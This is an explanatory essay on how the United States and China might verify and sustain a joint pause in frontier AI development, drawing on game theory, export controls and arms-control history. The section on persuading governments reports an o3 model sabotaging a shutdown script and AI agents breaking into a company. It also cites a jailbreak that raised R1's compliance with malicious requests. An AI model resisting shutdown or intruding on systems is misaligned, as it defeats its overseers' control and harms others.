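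Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight target secret projects, 12 target declared companies and researchers, and five target the use of declared chips. The last three would keep dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. Some are already common in other fields. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants. Companies could register their research plans in advance, and several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned work was under way. None of these would stop a determined government, but they would make it harder for a company to cheat without its government's help.

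Scher expects informants and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective for detecting secret projects. Governments could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial crime. The commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

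A large secret project is more likely than a small one to produce an informant. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of being reported that year, but a project of 20 would have only an 18% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, and a government would choose its most loyal staff. Scher worries about automated AI research because, once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project needs chips but hardly any people who could inform on it.

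There are two good replies to this pessimism. First, a ban would discourage most people from trying. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Second, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers must eventually test them on more chips. One commenter in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That estimate is also informal, but if it is even roughly right, a team with eight chips could not get very far alone.

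Inspectors could take advantage of this need for scale. Scher suggests reviewing the training code run on declared chips for relevant methods that were unknown before the ban. AI software could do most of the review and report only suspicious code, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. A secret team that made a discovery would then risk exposure if it used the discovery in a large, monitored data centre. The review doesn't help if the team also has a large hidden data centre. The research ban therefore depends heavily on the search for undeclared chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

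Of these measures, whistleblower schemes carry much less risk of government abuse than searches of researchers' homes or software that monitors everything an employee does.

### Starting before the tools are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research. Baker and colleagues (2025) thought that governments could probably get around the technical checks until engineers had made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, were more hopeful, despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They found that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. These views are compatible because all three groups expect the tools to work only if somebody pays to build and test them. Plan A estimates that the initial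 equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

A pause could begin before the best verification tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, the two governments could agree to switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This is technically simple but would be very expensive for the owners, who would lose the income from legal work. Better tools would mainly help by letting more chips keep running during a pause.

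Governments could also combine several imperfect checks. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: the three technical methods, informants, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If three of these each had a 70% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, all three would miss only 2.7% of violations. But their failures would probably be related, because a secret project with loyal staff and unregistered chips could escape the sensors, the interviews and the informants at once, leaving only the intelligence agencies to find it.

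## What would make states join a pause and stay in it?

A government will join a pause if it expects to do better by pausing than by racing, which depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks a race would be for everyone. The tables below use invented points for the United States and China. A joint pause is worth 0 to each. A country that races alone gains 4 points of power and its rival loses 4, while if both race, neither gains an advantage. Racing also harms both countries. In the first table, each can expect 1 point of damage if one country races and 2 points if both do. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

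| Low shared danger | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| US races | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 3 by racing and 0 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets −2 by racing and −5 by pausing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second table, the damage is 6 points if one country races and 8 if both do.

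| High shared danger | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| US races | −2, −10 | −8, −8 |

Now the United States prefers to pause if China pauses, but still prefers to race if China races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The United States should pause if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to pause. If the damage rose to 9 points when one country races and 11 when both do, that threshold would fall to 29%.

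Washington and Beijing may also disagree about how dangerous AI development is. If only Washington believes the danger is high, Beijing will race regardless, and Washington will race too once it realises this. Evidence of danger therefore has to convince both governments.

### What could change a government's mind

Many alarming AI results make racing look more attractive as well as more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its rival had mounted a Gatling gun. A government that reacts this way will want a comparable AI capability of its own.

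Evidence that nobody can control the technology should work better, because it makes winning less valuable. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, the model still sabotaged the script in seven. But the test was contrived, the model is old, and a simple instruction prevented most of the sabotage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, but the two governments responded with an alert system and talks, not a slowdown.

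States would have a stronger reason to join a pause if specialists in each country could reproduce a failure in their own models and couldn't fix it. An accident that seemed to be one company's fault would be less persuasive, and a rival country might see it as a chance to get ahead.

Terrorism is already a shared concern. In May Bessent said the United States and China would work on a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from getting powerful models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes this threat as a reason to talk that both governments can accept. But the threat is mainly a reason to guard models, not to build fewer of them. Guarding them would also demand more of China, whose companies publish many of their models' weights.

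### What the two countries could offer each other

If governments see little danger, the rewards for a joint pause have to be worth more than the 3 points a country could gain by racing alone. The rewards also have to stop if a country resumes development, since otherwise it could collect them and race anyway.

The easiest reward to offer is continued use of existing AI. This would suit China, which is good at putting technology to work on a large scale. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Washington could also let Chinese companies use American models. Anthropic currently refuses to serve companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, and Beijing has complained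 about such restrictions. But access would make the models easier to copy.

Chips are a more valuable offer, and Washington has already experimented with allowing their sale to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. The Federal Register text limits shipments of each product to half of what American customers receive. According to Fudan University, Washington then approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Together they could buy up to about 750,000 chips, equal to two-thirds of the total that Epoch AI could attribute to China.

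By late May, Nvidia had not delivered any chips. The rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. According to Fudan University, China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a supply it considers insecure, and Chinese-made AI chips already had more than 41% of the domestic market in 2025. Chips are also an awkward reward for pausing because they would help China restart AI development quickly. Washington could reduce this risk by sending small batches to monitored data centres and stopping deliveries if inspectors lost access.

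A state gives up less by sharing safety results, and China could use them. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a common technique for bypassing safeguards got a version of DeepSeek's R1 to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But a government that doesn't expect AI to be dangerous won't concede much in exchange for safety research, and nobody can withdraw a published result from a country that later breaks the pause.

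Beijing also wants a say in writing the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg consider an attempt to build a rival to Western institutions. Bessent has talked of putting "U.S. values" into AI models and spreading them worldwide, which leaves little room for China to help write the rules. A joint body would cost each government little money, but each would have to give up on writing the rules alone.

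A guarantee against being left behind may matter most. Suppose it halved the loss from pausing while the other country raced, from 4 points to 2. In the high-danger table, a country that paused alone would then get −8, the same as if it had raced, so it would do no worse by pausing first. To provide such a guarantee, the countries could agree to raise any limit on AI capabilities simultaneously, or store copies of approved models in a third country that would release them if either side cheated. A promise from the rival would not be enough, because China would need the guarantee most when the United States had just broken its word, and vice versa.

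### What penalties could do

Penalties can help too. With a 1-point penalty for racing in the high-danger table, a country would need only 25% confidence in its rival, instead of 50%, to prefer pausing. But the penalty has to depend on what the country does. A tariff or chip ban that China would face whether it paused or raced gives it no reason to pause.

Trade measures would hurt both the United States and China. Their tariff truce runs to 10 January 2027, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Each government can therefore answer sanctions with its own. This makes threats of small penalties more believable than threats of large ones, but a small penalty won't deter a government that expects AI to make it dominant.

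Loss of reputation takes fewer resources to impose, but other countries have to believe the evidence. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese project, it might not want to reveal how. The United States would also have to persuade countries that depend on trade with China. Reputation probably matters more to companies that need foreign customers than to a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

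### Do export controls help or hurt?

Export controls preserve the American lead, and US officials and Anthropic think this lead makes caution possible. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* argues that tighter controls and action against copying could secure a lead of 12–24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best with such a lead.

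There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and notes that executives at Chinese AI companies complain about scarce chips. Those complaints are real even though Anthropic competes with the companies. The evidence that a bigger American lead would make China more cooperative is much weaker. A lead also gives American companies time to be careful, but nothing forces them to use it that way.

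In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir is more sceptical of the controls. He points out that within a year of their being tightened, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. This shows that China can make some of the chips it can't buy, though it doesn't show that China can make enough to train frontier AI.

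Chinese officials argue that Washington can't sensibly ask for cooperation on AI while denying China the hardware. Lizzi Lee asks what such cooperation would look like. One possibility is that China could share accident reports or safety tests, which wouldn't require American chips. The question is much harder to answer for a pause, because China would have to give up its chance of catching up. Fudan University calls chips the most easily checked test of each side's sincerity in AI talks.

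Export controls can't fully serve both to protect the US lead and to bargain with China, because Washington can bargain only with controls it is willing to lift, and protecting the lead means keeping them however well China behaves. It could keep the controls on the newest chips and offer China older chips in return for inspections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested in November that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. He was describing a sale, though, and didn't ask for restraint in return.

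### The dispute over copying

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The US accusations of September 2026 against Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others concerned distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI also named MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and said the Chinese government was likely aware. They alleged that the companies bypassed regional restrictions through proxy services called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also claimed that Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

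The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of this discrepancy. The error doesn't disprove the copying, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim about how much Chinese progress depends on it.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry called distillation a normal practice and said that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions"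 but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The US agencies also accept that distillation is generally legitimate. They object to its scale and to companies getting around access rules, and the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address those objections.

A pause agreement would have to settle whether companies may train their models on the answers of foreign ones. If American models stayed frozen while Chinese companies kept learning from them, China would get closer to the frontier without necessarily breaking a limit on large training runs. Washington would probably call that cheating, while Beijing could call it permitted use of existing AI. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, but this could also cause trouble, because Chinese specialists testing an American model for safety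 would then need assurance that they were seeing its normal answers.

### The November chip rules

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions that extended its controls from chip sales to the rental of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rules also require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their use.

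China's Foreign Ministry called the rules "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its Commerce Ministry said they departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rules, which gave Treasury Secretary Bessent a part in both the rules and the AI talks.

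The Shenzhen summit went ahead anyway. In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI and, according to CNA, did not mention chips. China is evidently willing to cooperate on some things while chip controls remain, though The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests the dispute could affect the coming AI dialogue. The rules might even make a pause easier to check, since data centres now have to find out who ultimately owns the companies renting their chips. But China probably wouldn't trust these records if only American officials could use them.

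### Would one side comply while the other cheated?

Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would join a pause. They claim that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the agreement. They add that China is behind, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They consider verification "almost impossible" because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They therefore want Washington to deny China as much AI technology as possible and develop its own as fast as it can.

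The legal asymmetry is real. An American company that broke a pause would have to worry about lawsuits, journalists and employees who talk, while a Chinese company cheating with its government's help would have much less to fear. But Dodge and Hochberg infer China's intentions mainly from its record on trade and its political system, not from anything it has done under an AI agreement. Their view of verification is also hard to square with their own proposal. They say computing power isn't suitable for inspections or limits, yet want strict controls on chips, cloud access and even chips already sold. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it can do some of the work of verifying a pause, although inspectors would also need access inside China. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that discusses verification, with their editing.)

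Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that the United States will sign an agreement, obey it and then abandon it. An American president could make a sincere promise about AI and still be unable to bind the next one. The two governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but Fudan University notes that the planned second round never got onto the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025. Washington loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them that November. Democrats won both houses of Congress the same month, and an analyst told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised.

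Verification and reciprocity could help with both problems. Inspectors can look for banned training runs whether or not a country has independent courts. If each country's obligations last only while the other meets its own, neither has to keep pausing alone. Congress could write this condition into the law that imposed the pause, so that American companies could resume development after a confirmed Chinese violation.

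Reciprocity can work even if both governments see little danger. Suppose the first table gives the payoffs for one month, and each country races permanently once the other has cheated. A country that cheats gains 3 points in the first month and loses 2 in every later month. Cheating brings no net gain on average if there is at least a 60% chance each month that the contest will continue for another. But this holds only if each side notices cheating within a month and no single month of cheating is decisive. Because inspectors can still miss small hidden projects, reciprocity would work better for limited steps than for a full pause. It would also help if each country gave only what it could stop giving, such as monthly chip deliveries or access to a model.

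### Countries outside the deal

A third country would need a great many chips to overtake two paused superpowers. The United States and its allies control most of the supply, so countries in a pause could refuse to sell large clusters to those outside it. The November rules could be a model for this. They apply to companies based on where their ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't escape them by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia. Countries in the pause could use the same test to stop American and Chinese companies from moving their research abroad, though this wouldn't stop their researchers from taking jobs with foreign companies.

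The US Commerce Department has also said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and trade blacklists, according to The Vanguard USA. A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. If China joined in, a third country could no longer avoid such pressure by turning to the other superpower. However, it could still improve open-weight models with better algorithms, so supply limits would delay the emergence of a new leader but not necessarily prevent it.

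Middle powers would probably want something in return for accepting these limits. A country such as India or Brazil has no frontier lead to protect, and it could see a pause as two rich rivals keeping others from catching up. It would want reliable access to existing models, enough chips to run them, and help using them in hospitals, schools and industry. It would also want a vote on when limits change. Under Plan A, other countries would have little say, which might make the deal faster to negotiate but would give them less reason to enforce it.

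Amir thinks countries like Australia could draft rules that Washington and Beijing are too distrustful to propose to each other. He doubts this could produce a pause, because neither superpower would stop without being able to confirm that the other had. Instead, he suggests starting with crisis channels and human control over lethal force, which benefit each country even if its rival doesn't adopt them. Middle powers could do more for a pause if they controlled something both sides needed. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Singapore and Malaysia host data centres that Chinese companies rent. These countries could offer inspections in return for a secure supply of chips, and they would have more influence if they negotiated together.

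## What do past moratoria and arms control agreements show?

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when a deal would save both sides money and make both safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because the openness needed to prove a country is keeping its promise may also show its rival how to attack it. Most of the history below fits this explanation, though one of the five cases, a pause among biologists, held without inspectors.

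### Why arms control is rare

Fear of cheating can't fully explain the shortage of agreements, because a country could always let its rival come and look. Coe and Vaynman model one country that might secretly build a weapon and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to build the weapon costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and the watching country notices the attempt with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or war, all of which the watching country could offer as a reward for compliance. *W* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were caught and the deal collapsed. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, a deal can deter cheating if:

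[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] · *S* ≥ *λW* − *k*

The right side is the expected net gain from cheating. The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone finds out, or because it doesn't work yet and the watching country notices the attempt. Suppose *W* is 10, *S* is 4 and *k* is 0.5. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, the watching country needs a 22% chance of noticing it. At a 40% chance of success, the country needs a 79% chance of noticing. A pause on something a rival could build in weeks therefore needs much closer inspection than a pause on something that takes years.

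But inspectors also learn things they didn't come to check. Past some level of openness, the inspecting country would gain more by using that information in an attack or an arms build-up than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if it can work with less openness than that. If inspections revealed only what they were meant to check, the two countries in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

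Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. He had reason to, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A government that kept inspectors out of a military data centre during an AI pause could be misread just as easily.

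Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War. These cases include arms races that made up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Some historians instead stress what governments wanted from arms control. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, sometimes all in one treaty. These accounts can both be right, because inspection limits which deals are possible and a government's aims decide which of those it wants.

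### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the others did too. Talks on a permanent ban would begin on 31 October.

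All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. The United States ran a series in Nevada to finish as much of its atmospheric programme as it could, and the Soviet Union set off two more explosions in early November. Testing then stopped, but nobody built the monitoring posts. The pause depended on separate promises that each government could withdraw. After the first year, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised not to test unless the West did.

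The talks soon stalled over inspections. Seismometers could detect small underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. The Soviet Union wanted an effective veto over them. By spring 1960, the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a partial ban, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of settling the rest at that month's summit disappeared.

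Military leaders in both countries wanted to resume testing, and Khrushchev gave in first. He announced the decision at the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the tests began on 1 September. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history. A series that big takes a long time to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing during the moratorium. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks but delayed atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, partly to try diplomacy first.

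In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections, and that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. AI companies would have less trouble staying ready, since their engineers and data centres would still be serving customers during a pause. They could more easily restart quickly after a violation, which matters because Gan found that a slow restart by the leader shortens the time an agreement can last. But they could also more easily pass off secret preparations for a restart as ordinary business.

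The governments then spent two years negotiating over how many inspections to allow. American officials wanted 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. Suppose there were 100 such tremors and ten were tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, 20 inspections would have a 90% chance of catching at least one. The chance would fall to 58% with eight inspections and 27% with three. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position", the fear Coe and Vaynman describe.

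The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because the governments couldn't agree on how to check for them there. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but France and China kept testing in the atmosphere, and the superpowers made underground testing routine and continued to develop weapons that way. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that underground tests continued and the United States improved its own monitoring. An AI agreement might similarly ban very large training runs that inspectors could detect and allow smaller experiments, through which AI development would probably continue.

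### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to a ten-year halt on building battleships and battlecruisers, then the strongest weapons at sea. They scrapped many existing ships and limited the total tonnage each country could keep to the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. Replacement ships could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

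The treaty needed no inspectors because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one. American officials thought capital ships "easy to count and difficult to hide". Spies couldn't detect a slightly overweight ship, but the Admiralty thought small violations mattered little because anyone would notice a large one.

The navies then competed in ships whose numbers the treaty had not capped. Each could build any number of cruisers, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. All five were soon building cruisers at or near those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about what sort of cruisers to restrict. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines,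 and extended the halt on building battleships to the end of 1936.

The Washington treaty also let navies turn some unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which went on to replace the battleship as the most important warship. An AI agreement that limited the size of training runs could similarly push companies to develop better algorithms or get more out of models after training. Some of those methods might matter more than the training runs the agreement had stopped.

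Attempts to limit armies and air forces between the world wars failed altogether. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so a rival couldn't tell from spying alone whether a limit was being kept. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in Germany after the First World War. But Britain wouldn't accept inspectors at home, because they would have found its military stocks dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

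The fixed ratios also caused resentment. Many Japanese officers saw the limit of three-fifths of American tonnage as a mark of permanent inferiority, much as Beijing might see a pause that froze the American lead. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in late December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date its terms allowed.

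Those two years gave everyone time to prepare. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. That November, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old weight limit and had been in design since before the treaty ended. Japan hid the ship's true size behind screens, so even battleships were easier to conceal when a government made a real effort. Finke still considers the treaty a relative success. It restrained the most expensive kind of warship for 14 years, much longer than any AI pause now under discussion would need to last to be useful.

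### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on dangerous germs for medicine or defence. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

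The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as civilian and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists couldn't show otherwise until they studied the outbreak in the 1990s.

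The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. This weakens the case for relying on informants to expose secret AI projects. If only 10,000 people worked on the programme over 15 years, it produced one informant of his importance in 150,000 person-years, a rate of less than 0.001% per person per year. Staff in a closed country may keep a secret for a very long time if they can't travel and the state can punish their families.

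Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote after moving to the United States that he had long assumed the Americans had a secret weapons programme too. A visit to American sites in 1991 convinced him that they didn't. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have corrected his suspicion earlier, and that suspicion had helped him justify breaking the treaty.

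President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violations in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but Russia never opened its military ones, and the visits soon stopped. Other members spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. The convention still has 189 members, and none has formally left. However, Finke notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and that Russia has accused the United States.

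Among these cases, the convention is the strongest warning about restrictions on AI research. A few people in an ordinary-looking building can do the banned work, and much of it closely resembles permitted work. A long membership list and an absence of withdrawals are very weak evidence that members are complying with such a ban.

### Strategic arms, from SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic weapons in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 with SALT I, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites. SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries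 fitted many of their missiles with several. A limit on AI chips that ignored algorithms would have a similar weakness.

Satellites weren't enough to verify limits on shorter-range missiles, because mobile launchers could move at night. In talks that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their most secret factories either. After talks restarted in 1985, the United States suggested intrusive inspections at only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military strength. These shifts led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces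 (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

This is the most encouraging precedent for AI verification. Engineers had built a device that checked one thing and revealed little else, so the negotiators didn't have to choose between full access and no access. Sensors that detect training from a chip's power supply could serve the same purpose. However, an AI company can disguise a training run, whereas a missile could be identified by its size.

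New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the numerical limits. It said it couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. The inspection methods had worked for years, but the two governments no longer wanted each other's officers on their bases.

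New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but President Trump never formally replied. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Trump calling the treaty a "bad deal" and reports that his administration wanted a new one covering China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries still had no limits and that Washington was holding out for something better.

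New START still had no successor in late November 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Beijing still insists that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. New START became less attractive to one of its two parties as a third country grew stronger, and an AI pause between the United States and China could face the same problem if another country began to catch up.

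The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is slow to act on cheating because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty supports this criticism, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but didn't leave until 2019. New START supports it less, because both governments said they were still keeping to the numerical limits after inspections ended. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that verified treaties probably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. New START expired in February, which is too recent to test his claim, although Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* cites experts who think each country could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years.

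### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes for a toxin or for cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

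In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They replaced most of it with safety precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the conference advised against the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

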